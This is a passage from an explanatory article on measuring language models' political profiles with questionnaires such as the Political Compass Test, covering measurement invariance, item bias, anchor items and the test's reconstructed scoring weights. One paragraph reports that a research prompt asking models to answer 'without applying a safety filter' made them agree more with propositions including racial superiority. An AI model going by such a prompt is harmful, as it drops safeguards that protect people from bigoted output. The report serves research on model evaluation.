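# Do political questionnaires measure the same thing in language models across wordings, languages and response modes?

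## Political profiles of language models and what makes them comparable

Researchers have been giving political questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, since the winter of 2022–23. A model's political profile is the position or label that the questionnaire assigns to its answers. A popular choice is the Political Compass Test (PCT), an online questionnaire with 62 statements that yields two coordinates, each from -10 to +10. The economic coordinate runs from left (negative) to right (positive), and the social coordinate runs from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive).

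*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) reports scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 from the same procedure in English and French. GPT-5.2 scored (-5.7, -6.1) in English and (-7.4, -6.9) in French, where the first number is the economic score. Qwen-2.5 scored (-6.3, -6.0) in English and (-6.0, -6.7) in French. On economics, Qwen-2.5 is therefore to the left of GPT-5.2 in English but to the right of it in French.

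Averaging across languages to decide which model is further left assumes that the four economic scores are on the same scale. So does trusting the English version because it is the original. The scores alone don't guarantee this. Survey researchers face the same difficulty when they compare people in two countries who have answered two translations of a questionnaire. They look for measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way under each condition.

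### The questionnaires

The Political Compass, the website that hosts the PCT, says it started in 2001 out of dissatisfaction with the single left-right axis. Its example is France's National Front, which is labelled far-right although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialists'. According to the site, the party is extreme in its social attitudes, which is why the test also has a social axis.

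The Political Compass Test consists of 62 one-sentence propositions. Respondents answer each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Typical items are "The rich are too highly taxed" and "All authority should be questioned". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) counts 14 propositions on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, seven on one's country and the world, six on sex and five on religion. Some have an obvious political direction, but it is harder to see in others, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things". The test's website converts the answers into coordinates using a weighted sum, but does not publish the weights.

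In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) see no reason to treat the origin of the chart, (0, 0), as the average position of the public anywhere, even though it looks like the political centre. As far as they know, nobody has substantially revised the propositions or the weights since 2001, and what counts as mainstream differs between countries and decades.

Many other tests resemble the PCT. One is the Political Coordinates Test from the quiz site IDRlabs, which also has two axes. IDRlabs says that all major political groups had a say in the test's design, and it criticizes a rival test for leading questions like "Isn't it sad that…". The PCT has a similar proposition, which begins "It's a sad reflection on our society". Röttger and colleagues suspect that many alternatives to the PCT rest on even weaker foundations. They note that IDRlabs also offers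 a test for which Greek god one resembles, though this doesn't show that its political test is flawed.

*I don't get it* (Kamoen and Holleman, 2017) defines voting advice applications as online tools that give users voting advice based on their answers to political attitude questions. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat had 38 statements for the 2021 federal election, with "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" as options. Switzerland's Smartvote had 75 questions in 2023 and a four-point scale from no to yes. Parties or candidates answer the same questions, so a model's answers can be compared with theirs. For example, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) uses 184 elected members of the Swiss National Council as its benchmark.

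Opinion surveys such as Pew's Global Attitudes have a similar advantage because researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real populations. The PCT is still in use alongside these alternatives. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) combines it with opinion-survey questions and German voting-advice theses.

### The first profiles, 2023–2024

The early studies tested models that are now several generations old, but they set the pattern for later studies.

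Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, questioned ChatGPT within weeks of its release. They took 130 distinct statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, its Dutch counterpart StemWijzer and the PCT, and used 630 prompts in total, including repeats, rewordings and translations. ChatGPT's answers agreed most with the Greens in both Germany (an alignment score of 72.4 percent) and the Netherlands (47 percent), and fell in the left-libertarian quadrant of the PCT.

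Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, gave ChatGPT the PCT 100 times in shuffled order, then repeated this while telling the model to answer as an average Democrat or Republican. Across the 62 items, the default answers correlated at 0.96 with the "Democrat" answers and at -0.12 with the "Republican" ones. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 tests to 24 chat models, running each test ten times per model. The average PCT position was (-3.69, -4.19). Most of the other tests also placed the models left of centre. The clear exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrist.

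The lean has persisted in newer models. In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues varied language, instructions and answer format across 300 configurations per model and still found that most of their eight open models lean libertarian-left on average.

Early studies reported different political positions for versions of the same model. Röttger and colleagues searched for every article that had used the PCT on a language model by February 2024 and found 12, all of which had tested some version of GPT-3.5. Hartmann and colleagues placed it at about (-7, -5), and Motoki and colleagues at about (-4, -4). The review lists three positions for a single version, text-davinci-003: about (-5, -5) when the researcher told the model to choose one of the options, about (0, -4) when the model wrote free text that a classifier sorted into agreement or disagreement, and (2, 3), in the right-authoritarian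 quadrant, when the model wrote free text in response to a Bangla translation. Because the procedure also changed each time, it would be rash to attribute these differences to a change in the model's politics.

Motoki and colleagues asked whether the PCT has adequate psychometric properties, but said this was "not an important issue" for their purposes. That is reasonable for their main result, which compares the model's default answer to each item with its answer to the same item when playing a role. Each item serves as its own control, and the axes and weights play no part. But the questionnaire's properties matter a good deal once a researcher adds up a model's answers into coordinates and compares them with another model's. Levy Yeyati and colleagues make such comparisons, using a scoring formula taken from Motoki and colleagues' paper.

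### What a score is supposed to measure

The vocabulary for this problem comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and a school arithmetic test can illustrate it. The problems on the test are its items, and the construct is the attribute the test should measure, here skill at arithmetic. Nobody can observe that skill directly, so psychometricians treat it as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that is inferred from the answers and is supposed to explain why pupils who solve one problem tend to solve the others too. The test is reliable if a pupil who sits it again next week gets roughly the same mark, and valid if the mark reflects skill at arithmetic. A test full of long word problems might be reliable but not valid, because it could rank pupils very consistently by how well they read. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to language models in *Large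 language model psychometrics* and count measurement invariance among the principles that a test must meet.

Reliability is easy to check in a language model because researchers can repeat the test immediately. Rozado found that scores varied little across ten runs. For the chat models, the median standard deviation was 6.7 percent of the mean score. Motoki and colleagues found more variation in ChatGPT, where the scores for some roles crossed an axis from one run to the next. But even when scores vary little, repeating one procedure cannot show what scores another language or answer format would produce.

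Suppose half the pupils take the arithmetic test in their first language and half in their second. Two pupils who are equally good at arithmetic, one from each half, have the same chance of getting a bare sum right, but the one reading in a second language is less likely to solve a wordy problem about train timetables. A difference in scores between the two halves then reflects reading as well as arithmetic. The test would be invariant if pupils with equal arithmetic skill had the same chance of answering each item correctly in either language.

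Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formal definition, which goes back to William Meredith's work of 1993. In the terms that suit questionnaires for language models, it reads

F(X | latent position, condition) = F(X | latent position)

where X stands for the answers and F for their probability distribution. Once one knows where a respondent stands, knowing the condition adds nothing to one's ability to predict the answers. Meredith's definition concerned groups of people. Here a condition, such as a language, a wording or a response mode, takes the place of the group. If 30 in 100 respondents at some economic position agree in English that the rich are too highly taxed, then 30 in 100 respondents at that position must agree in French, and the same must hold at every other position and for the whole pattern of answers. This is a strict standard, and psychometricians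 usually test weaker levels of it.

The definition does not require equal scores. GPT-5.2 might give answers further to the left in French on every economic issue, perhaps because of the French text in its training data. Its latent position would then differ between the languages, and the questionnaire could be perfectly invariant even though the score moved by 1.7 points. Alternatively, the French wording of a few items might make the left-wing option easier to pick, in which case the questionnaire caused the shift. The two scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. Equal scores would not establish invariance either, since distortions on different items can cancel out. An experiment that records how far a score moves therefore gives a warning but does not test invariance. Levy Yeyati and colleagues state explicitly that their experiment is not a full latent-variable test.

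Sühr and colleagues raise a more radical objection. They argue that human tests are calibrated on human populations, and that a score from outside those populations need not carry its usual meaning. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may return a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot is dead. The objection applies most directly to comparisons between models and people, as when Röttger and colleagues plot Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart as their models. Comparing GPT-5.2 with Qwen-2.5, or with itself in French, requires weaker assumptions, because the PCT could in principle measure something stable in language models that differs from what it measures in voters. Researchers would still have to show that it measures the same thing in each model and condition.

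### Three claims that a profile can support

How much invariance a researcher needs depends on what they want to conclude. As a simplification, suppose the score under a given condition equals the latent position multiplied by a stretch factor, plus an offset, plus noise.

The least demanding use of a profile is to place a model in a region, for example to say that GPT-5.2 falls in the left-libertarian quadrant. This does not require exact invariance, only errors smaller than the model's distance from the border. GPT-5.2 has an economic score of -5.7, so distortions would have to add up to nearly six points to move it to the economic right. That margin is comfortable but does not rule out a change of side, since the listed economic scores of text-davinci-003 lie seven points apart. The quadrants are also defined relative to the test's own zero, which need not be anybody's political centre.

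A ranking claim puts model A to the left of model B. If both models answer under the same condition, and the condition distorts both in the same way, their order doesn't change. For example, an English version that pushed every model two points to the left would leave the ranking intact. A ranking becomes unreliable when a distortion affects the models unequally, for instance because one of them tends to agree with statements whatever their content. The questionnaire therefore has to work the same way for both models, and also in both languages if A answered in English and B in French. A ranking may also hold under only one condition, as seems to be the case for Qwen-2.5 and GPT-5.2.

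A distance claim, such as that a model moved by two points, is the most demanding. Comparing scores across two conditions requires a point to be the same size and zero to be in the same place in both. If the French version stretched every position by 30 percent, or shifted every position by -1.7, GPT-5.2's score would go from -5.7 to -7.4 with no change in its latent position. Neither effect can be the whole explanation, because Qwen-2.5 moved slightly to the right in French. Either the two models really shift in different directions, or the French questionnaire works differently in each of them.

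Even when the condition is fixed, the distance between two scores may not reflect a difference in positions. If a company updates a model and its English score moves two points towards the centre, the new version may have switched sides on some propositions, or it may only have picked "agree" where the old one picked "strongly agree".

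## How tests of measurement invariance and differential item functioning work

Latent positions can't be observed, so researchers apply Meredith's definition by assuming a simple statistical model of how a position leads to an answer, estimating its parameters under each condition and testing whether they are equal. Researchers in the factor analysis tradition usually test a whole questionnaire at once, while those in the item response theory (IRT) tradition usually examine one item at a time for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if respondents at the same position answer it differently in different conditions.

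### From a position to an answer

The factor model for one item, which Sühr and colleagues apply to language models, is

answer = intercept + loading × latent position + error

For example, answers to the PCT statement "The rich are too highly taxed" can be numbered from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree". The latent position is economic, with zero at the average respondent and higher values further right. The intercept is the expected answer of a respondent at zero, and the loading is how much the expected answer rises with each unit to the right. With an invented intercept of 2.2 and loading of 0.6, the expected answer is 2.8 for a respondent one unit to the right of zero and 1.6 for a respondent one unit to the left. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a generally right-wing respondent's dislike of one tax cut. An item with a loading near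 zero reveals almost nothing about the respondent's position.

This model treats the step from "disagree" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, accept that simplification for items with five or more options if the answers are roughly normally distributed. The PCT has four options, so it needs the ordered version of the model. In that version, the respondent has a continuous inclination to agree, equal to the loading times the latent position, plus error, and thresholds divide this inclination into the available options. Suppose the thresholds are -1, 0.2 and 1.5. An inclination below -1 produces "strongly disagree", one between -1 and 0.2 produces "disagree", and so on. The thresholds serve the same purpose as the intercept, and analysts typically set the intercept to zero,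 as *Does strict invariance matter* explains.

Thresholds can show changes that a single intercept would obscure. If a translator translates "strongly agree" as a milder phrase, the top threshold might drop from 1.5 to 1. More respondents would then choose the strongest option, but the threshold between agreeing and disagreeing would not change.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Factor analysts usually test invariance by fitting a series of models to the answers from all conditions, each holding more parameters equal across conditions than the one before.

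Configural invariance requires only that the same items belong to the same factors, or latent variables. For the PCT, this would mean that the economic items form one group and the social items another in both English and French. The researcher lets the loadings and intercepts differ between the languages and checks whether the model fits the answers acceptably. If the model doesn't fit, the two versions have no common structure to compare. Even if it fits, Leitgöb and colleagues allow no comparison of scores at this level, because the scale's unit or zero point may still differ between the languages.

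Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. A step to the right then raises the expected answer to a given item by the same amount in both languages, so the two scales have the same unit but may not have the same zero point. Researchers can then compare how political position relates to other variables. For example, they could test whether an instruction to answer as a conservative moves models as far in French as in English.

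Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, or equal thresholds for ordered options, and is required for comparing average positions. Suppose the tax item has a loading of 0.6 in both languages but an intercept of 2.2 in English and 1.9 in French. Respondents with the same position then answer 0.3 lower in French on average. Attributing this difference to politics would wrongly place them half a unit further left in French (0.3 divided by 0.6). The claim that GPT-5.2 is further left in French than in English therefore requires scalar invariance or a good substitute for it. Strict invariance also requires equal error variances, but most applied studies don't test it because comparing latent averages doesn't depend on it.

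Extra constraints cannot improve a model's fit, so the researcher measures at each step how much worse the fit gets. The chi-square difference test compares this loss of fit with what chance would produce if the constraints were true. In large samples, the test tends to reject invariance because of trivial differences. Many researchers therefore look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than a baseline in which the items are unrelated. A CFI close to 1 indicates a good fit.

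The usual cut-off, a fall in CFI of more than 0.01, comes from simulations in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007). According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, the full recommendation for samples above 300 is that a fall of that size counts against equal loadings if one of two measures of misfit also rises, either RMSEA by more than 0.015 or SRMR by more than 0.03.

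*Creativity as a Means to Well-Being in Times of COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a survey in three countries. CFI was 0.928 for the configural model, 0.922 with equal loadings and 0.881 with equal intercepts. By the 0.01 rule, the loadings pass and the intercepts fail. RMSEA rose by only 0.010 at the last step, which was within the study's own limit, so the conclusion about the intercepts depended on CFI.

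Researchers disagree about how strict the cut-offs should be, and other cut-offs would change the result. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a CFI change of 0.002 worked well as a cut-off in their simulations. By that standard, even the loadings in the three-country survey would fail. Items with ordered response options have their own cut-offs. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores* used a cut-off of 0.05 for the RMSEA change for loadings, but only 0.01 at the scalar step, together with a CFI change of 0.002.

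### When only some items are invariant

Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data, so researchers often fall back on partial invariance. They let the parameters of items that function differently vary across conditions and keep the others equal. By convention, at least two items must have equal loadings and intercepts. These items make positions comparable across conditions, and the remaining items still help to locate respondents within each condition. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient, but also later simulations in which it worked well under various conditions.

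Sometimes even a partial invariance model fails. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed a 12-item measure of how trustworthy people in 68 countries and regions consider scientists. The data supported equal loadings but not equal intercepts, and the partial model did not converge. Yang and Ma then used alignment, a method that sets each country's average and spread to keep the differences between item parameters small. It gave usable results for only two of the measure's four factors.

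Yang and Ma report that 62 of the 68 places changed rank compared with the original score. Alignment explained little of this movement, because dropping the other two factors was enough to change the rank of 62 places. When they compared aligned and unaligned scores on the same six items, 36 places changed rank, typically by one position, and the rank correlation was 0.995. A ranking can therefore stay fairly accurate when scalar invariance fails, provided that the distortions are modest compared with the real differences.

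### Differential item functioning

Item response theory models the probability of each answer. For an item with two options, agree and disagree, Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, start from the two-parameter model, which one can write as

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

Here θ is the latent position. The location b is the position at which a respondent has a 50 percent chance of agreeing, and the discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises with θ around b. Discrimination corresponds to the loading in the factor model, and location is related to the threshold.

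Suppose the tax item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a location of 0 in English. The French translation is a little stronger, closer to "far too highly taxed", so its location is 0.8. A respondent at position 0 agrees with the English version half the time. In French the exponent is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the chance that the same respondent, with the same politics, agrees falls to 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23 percent.

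The translation might instead be vague, so that agreement depends less on economic position. The location could then stay at 0 while the discrimination falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The table shows the chance of agreement at five positions for all three versions of this invented item.

| Latent position | English original (a = 1.5, b = 0) | Stronger translation (a = 1.5, b = 0.8) | Vaguer translation (a = 0.75, b = 0) |
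|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 5% | 1% | 18% |
| -1 | 18% | 6% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 57% | 68% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% | 82% |

The stronger translation shows uniform DIF because it lowers the log odds of agreement by 1.2 at every position, although the gap in percentage points is largest near the middle. The vaguer translation shows non-uniform DIF because its effect depends on the respondent's position. It makes respondents on the left agree more often and those on the right less often. If a sample were spread evenly around zero, the average rate of agreement would not change, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the problem.

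A researcher needs respondents at different positions to tell the two patterns apart. This could be difficult with language models, since most of the models tested so far lean the same way. If every model sat at -1, the vaguer translation would raise agreement from 18 to 32 percent, and so would a translation with the original discrimination and a location of -0.5.

With four ordered options, all the thresholds may shift together, or only one may move, as in the example of the milder "strongly agree". The discrimination may also change.

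One long-established test for DIF uses logistic regression to predict the answer to one item from the respondent's total score, the condition, and the interaction between the two. An effect of condition at a given total score indicates uniform DIF, and an interaction indicates non-uniform DIF. The method's weak point is its use of the total score as a proxy for the latent position. If several items have DIF, they distort the total, and the test then matches respondents whose positions differ. The same thing happens if the total leaves out something relevant. For example, an item about welfare might draw on social as well as economic attitudes, so respondents with the same economic score could answer it differently.

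Wallin and Huang stress that a statistically detectable difference may be too small to matter. The effect on the total score also depends on whether the items shift it in the same direction. Ten items that behaved like the stronger translation would lower the expected total for a respondent at position 0 by about 2.7 agreements out of ten, while five items shifting each way would leave it almost unchanged.

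### What if every item shifts?

Suppose now that the French version moves the location of every economic item by 0.8, after the researcher has coded the items so that agreement is always the right-wing answer. The model depends only on the difference between position and location, and

θ - (b + 0.8) = (θ - 0.8) - b

The left-hand side describes an unchanged respondent answering a shifted questionnaire, while the right-hand side describes a respondent who has moved 0.8 to the left answering an unshifted one. Both give the same probability for every answer to every item. Repeating the questionnaire wouldn't help, nor would adding items if they shifted as well. Psychometricians call this an identification problem, because we cannot tell from the data which description is true. GPT-5.2's move to the left in French raises the same problem to the extent that any translation bias affects all the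 items alike.

The standard remedy is an anchor item, which works the same way in all conditions. If the researcher knows that one item has the same location in English and French, any change in how it is answered must come from the respondent's position. The researcher can then use that item to put both conditions on a common scale and test the other items against it.

The results therefore depend on choosing the right anchor. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items of equal discrimination, where the shifts between two groups are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds. If an analyst mistakenly uses the fifth item as the anchor, which fixes its shift at zero, the estimated shifts become -0.8, -0.8, -0.8, -0.2 and 0, and the second group's average position appears to rise by 0.8. The three items that had no shift now seem to have large ones, the item with the largest shift seems to have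 none, and the model fits the answers exactly as well as before.

*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) shows the same danger in a real exam. Two groups of students took the exam in back-to-back sessions, with different versions of 13 questions. With the first question as the anchor, nearly all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. The paper settled on the twelfth question as a better anchor.

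Using several anchors can help analysts detect a faulty one, because usually no single shift will fit them all. But if all the anchors are off by the same amount, a single shift will fit them and the fault won't show. Analysts can also search for anchors by starting with a provisional set, dropping items that show DIF and repeating until the set stops changing. Each round's results depend on the previous round's anchors, so the final set may still be wrong.

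Another approach assumes that most items are sound, so the analyst doesn't need to know that a particular item is a valid anchor. In the five-item example, the analyst could choose the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute item effects. With equal discriminations, this shift is the median of the item shifts, which is zero here, so the method gives the correct answer. If three of the five items had shifted by 0.8, the median would have been 0.8 and the method would have wrongly flagged the two sound items.

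Some changes in how items work can be detected without an anchor. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) cites a result by Bechger and Maris that the relative difficulty of two items is identifiable even when their separate difficulties are not. If the gap in difficulty between two economic items changes from English to French, at least one of the items has changed, though we can't tell which from the answers. Acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, can also be detected if the questionnaire is balanced, because it produces more left-wing answers on some items and more right-wing answers on others. A single change in political position could not produce both.

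Anchors are easier to find in some conditions than in others. If a researcher rewords one PCT item and the model answers each item in a separate conversation, the 61 unchanged items are natural anchors. Switching the language or the response mode changes all 62 items, so the researcher needs outside evidence, such as a careful review of the translations or an independent measure of the model's position.

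### A human example: authoritarianism in Black and White Americans

American surveys often measure authoritarianism with four questions about raising children. In each question, respondents choose between two qualities, such as independence and respect for elders, or self-reliance and obedience. Black Americans score higher than White Americans on this scale, yet they express more egalitarian policy preferences. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, used four national surveys from 2008 and 2016 to examine whether the questions work the same way for both groups.

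Zheng added four anchor items to the child-rearing questions in each survey and ran the sequence of tests described above. The chi-square tests did not reject equal loadings in any of the four surveys (p-values from 0.096 to 0.714), but they rejected equal thresholds in all of them (p-values of about 0.001 or less). Because the chi-square test tends to reject too readily in large samples, its failure to reject equal loadings is fairly reassuring. The threshold result is harder to judge, since p-values alone don't show how large the differences are.

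In most of the surveys, Black respondents chose the authoritarian option at a lower level of latent authoritarianism than White respondents. This would happen if, for example, preferring respect for elders reflected family norms more than a liking for hierarchy. One of the 2008 surveys, the Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project, showed the opposite pattern on three of the four questions. After Zheng allowed for the differences in thresholds, the gap between the groups shrank but did not disappear, though that survey was again an exception.

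The estimate of the remaining gap depends on the anchors, and these look unreliable. They include questions about enjoying complex problems and, in one survey, ratings of warmth towards Latino, Asian and Jewish people and the alt-right. When Zheng tested the anchors on their own, equal thresholds failed in three of the four surveys. Comparing the groups' averages requires a common zero, but equal loadings fix only the scale's unit, as the equation with the 0.8 shift shows. Zheng argues that anchors need only equal loadings, but writes elsewhere in the paper that separating the groups' latent averages takes at least one item with equal loadings and thresholds.

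The anchors in the exceptional 2008 survey have another weakness. Their loadings among White respondents are all below 0.06 in absolute size, so a half-unit change in authoritarianism would change a respondent's inclination to agree by less than 0.03. Items so weakly related to authoritarianism can hardly establish how authoritarian anyone is. The anchored model recovers the true gap well in Zheng's simulations, but the anchors there are invariant by construction, so the simulations don't settle whether the survey's anchors are adequate. The evidence that thresholds differ is therefore stronger than the estimate of how much of the racial gap is real.

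The items of a political questionnaire could easily be as strongly related to one another in French as in English, even if average positions were not comparable between the two languages.

### The same models answer in every condition

Zheng compared two separate groups of people. Experiments on language models usually test the same model under each condition, for example GPT-5.2 in English and then in French. Thirty models tested in two languages produce thirty pairs of profiles, so treating them as sixty independent respondents would misdescribe the data.

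Survey researchers face the same situation when they question the same people twice. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* explains that they often fit a single-group model to data in wide format, with one row per respondent. For the PCT in two languages, each row would hold one language model's 62 English answers and 62 French answers. The statistical model would have separate latent variables for the English and French positions and let them correlate. It would also let each item's errors correlate across languages. If a language model rejects astrology more strongly in English than its overall position predicts, it probably does so in French too, and the two answers should not count as independent evidence. The researcher then applies the usual sequence of constraints, first setting each item's loadings equal across the two languages and then its thresholds.

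The pairing makes comparisons more precise. Suppose that models' positions have a standard deviation of 1 in each language and a correlation of 0.9 between languages. The difference between a model's two positions then has a standard deviation of about 0.45. A researcher who wrongly treated the two sets of positions as unrelated would calculate about 1.41, which would make a real shift of half a unit much harder to detect.

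*Psychometric refinement of the study-related perfectionism scale in Chinese adolescents* reports an example in which 133 students answered a four-item questionnaire with ordered options twice over seven weeks. Equal loadings were acceptable (p = 0.253), but equal thresholds for all four items were not (p = 0.002). Requiring equal thresholds for only two stable items did not significantly worsen the fit (p = 0.173), and those two items served as anchors for comparing the students over time.

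Once the repeated-measures model has a sound anchor, it can also divide up an observed change. Leitgöb and colleagues present a formula for the average answer to one item:

change in answer = change in intercept + (change in loading × new position) + (old loading × change in position)

Suppose an item has an intercept of 2.0 and a loading of 0.5 in English, where the models' average position is 0. In French the intercept is 1.8, the loading is 0.6 and the average position is -0.5, which is further to the left. The average answer falls from 2.0 to 1.5. Only half of this drop, 0.25, comes from the change in position. The rest comes from differences in how the item works in the two languages, with 0.2 due to the intercept and 0.05 to the loading.

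Answers paired across languages still need an anchor, because a model may hold a different position in each language. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) correctly pairs Chinese and English answers by model, repetition and item, and states that its item differences are not conventional DIF, which is adjusted for a latent trait.

The same problem arises in research on ability tests for language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) notes that classical DIF analysis requires groups matched on ability, and describes this matching as ill-defined when the language itself affects how well models perform. It instead checks whether the items' estimated parameters keep the same rank order across languages. This check can reveal items that change relative to one another, but not a shift that makes every item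 harder by the same amount. A repeated-measures test with defensible anchors could detect more, if language models' answers can provide the data it needs.

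## How the Political Compass turns answers into coordinates

Most studies that give the PCT to language models never estimate a loading or a threshold. They convert the answers into coordinates with the test's own rule, which assigns a fixed number of points, positive or negative, to each option of each item. Levy Yeyati and colleagues write the rule as

economic score = economic points / 8 + 0.38

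social score = social points / 19.5 + 2.41

Wikipedia's article on *The Political Compass* quotes the site's FAQ, which cites "a strict policy against releasing" the scoring details.

A given answer to an item earns the same points in every condition. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied one set of points to the test's official versions in 14 languages, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues did the same in three. Comparing the scores assumes that each item has equal loadings and thresholds in all of those languages, an assumption the scoring rule does not test.

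### Recovering the weights

Debevc and colleagues worked out the weights by submitting 372 randomly completed answer sheets to the test's website and recording the coordinates. If the score is a weighted sum, each sheet gives one linear equation per axis, and the unknowns are the points for each option. There are 62 × 4 = 248 options, but only the differences between an item's options matter, since adding a point to all four and subtracting it from the constant leaves the score unchanged. Each axis therefore has 186 unknown differences, three per item, and one unknown constant, so a few hundred sheets are enough.

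The researchers fitted the weights to 322 of the sheets and used them to predict the other 50. The typical error was about 0.003 points on both axes. If the website rounds its coordinates to two decimals, rounding alone would produce an error of that size, so any hidden rule for particular combinations of answers could have little effect on the coordinates.

The recovered weights assign 18 items to the economic axis and 43 to the social axis, and no item counts towards both. The remaining item, which states that a genuine free market requires restrictions on monopoly-building multinationals, counts towards neither. Debevc and colleagues checked this on the website, where the coordinates stayed the same whichever answer they chose for that item. Gurgurov and colleagues used an earlier reconstruction with 17 economic and 45 social items, which treats this item and one other differently.

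Changing an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" moves the score by an average of 1.11 points on economic items and 0.47 points on social items. The larger economic weights compensate for the smaller number of economic items, so both axes are about 20 points long (18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47). But they also make the economic score sensitive to changes in a few answers. GPT-5.2's shift of 1.7 points to the left in French is equivalent to reversing about one and a half average economic items. In English, the economic scores of GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 differ by the equivalent of half an item.

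In the previous section's invented tax item, a faulty French translation with stronger wording cut agreement from 50 to 23 percent for a respondent at position 0. If that respondent answered only "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", the translation would move their expected economic score 0.3 points to the left under the same weights (0.27 × 1.11).

The weights vary surprisingly little within an axis. Those of the social items range from 0.36 to 0.57 points, so "Astrology accurately explains many things" counts at least three fifths as much as the item on the death penalty. A factor analysis would estimate the loadings from people's or models' answers, and might well show that answers to the astrology item are only weakly related to authoritarianism.

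The spacing of the options also affects the score, and it can't be even for every item. Debevc and colleagues calculate that uniformly random answers give a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. With evenly spaced options, the average spans would give only about 3.1 and 1.3, and the reported variation in spans is too small to explain the difference. If the options are symmetrical around the middle of each item, moving from "disagree" to "agree" changes the economic score roughly three times as much as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". Switching between agreement and disagreement would therefore usually change the score more than a change in intensity.

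### Scores without reading the questions

A model can get a political profile even if its answers don't depend on the propositions. Random answers average to (0, 0), but a single random set of answers can land some distance away, since the variances above correspond to standard deviations of 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. About a quarter of random sets would fall in the left-libertarian quadrant.

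Averaging a model's answers removes their scatter and can make the model look centrist. Debevc and colleagues calculate the expected score from the probabilities that a model assigns to the four options, without sampling an answer. With this method, a model that gives every option 25 percent scores exactly zero on both axes. A model with firm left-wing views on half the economic issues and equally firm right-wing views on the other half also scores zero on both axes if its social answers balance too.

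Giving the same answer to every item has a different effect. The economic items are balanced, with agreement counting as left-wing on nine and right-wing on nine, so a constant answer leaves the economic score near zero. The social items split 31 to 12 by the direction of agreement. Always choosing the same outer option should therefore move the social score by about

(31 - 12) × 0.47 / 2 = 4.5 points

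Debevc and colleagues give the coordinates for constant "strongly disagree" as (0.0, +4.36) and call this an authoritarian bias. The sign appears to be wrong, because rejecting mostly authoritarian propositions should give a negative, libertarian score. Röttger and colleagues print all 62 propositions. Among the social ones, 31 express an authoritarian or traditionalist view, for example that accepting discipline is the most important thing for children to learn, and 12 express the opposite, such as the one against criminalizing marijuana possession. The direction of a few items, such as the one on astrology, is debatable, but there are too few of these to reverse the majority.

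Debevc and colleagues' own results also suggest the opposite sign. One of their prompts told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In free-text runs, this prompt made models more willing to agree with several propositions, including one about racial superiority, and raised the social score (higher is more authoritarian) by 0.59 to 3.12 points in all 12 model variants. Always answering "strongly disagree" should therefore give a social score of about -4.4, on the libertarian side, and always answering "strongly agree" about +4.4.

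The sign matters because most published profiles are libertarian, and a habit of disagreeing could account for part of such a score. It could not account for all of GPT-5.2's English score of (-5.7, -6.1), which is further left and more libertarian than any constant answer would produce. If a model chose "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree" ten percentage points more often on every item, its social score would fall by about 0.9 points, which equals the standard deviation of the five models' English social scores in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' experiment.

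Gurgurov and colleagues found that all seven of their models disagreed slightly more often than they agreed, but this is hard to interpret. Real libertarian answers would produce some excess of disagreement, since a perfectly consistent libertarian would disagree with 31 of the 43 social items (72 percent). A preference for early options would have the same effect, because the prompt listed the two "disagree" options before the two "agree" options.

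### Reversing the options

Language models often choose an option because of its position in the list or its answer key, such as the letter A. Debevc and colleagues counter this by presenting the same options in four arrangements, reversing the order of the labels, the keys, both or neither. With the keys A to D, three habits that ignore the content of the options produce the following answers.

| Arrangement, in the order listed | Always picks the first option | Always picks A | Always picks "strongly disagree" |
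|---|---|---|---|
| A strongly disagree … D strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly disagree | strongly disagree |
| A strongly agree … D strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly agree | strongly disagree |
| D strongly disagree … A strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly disagree |
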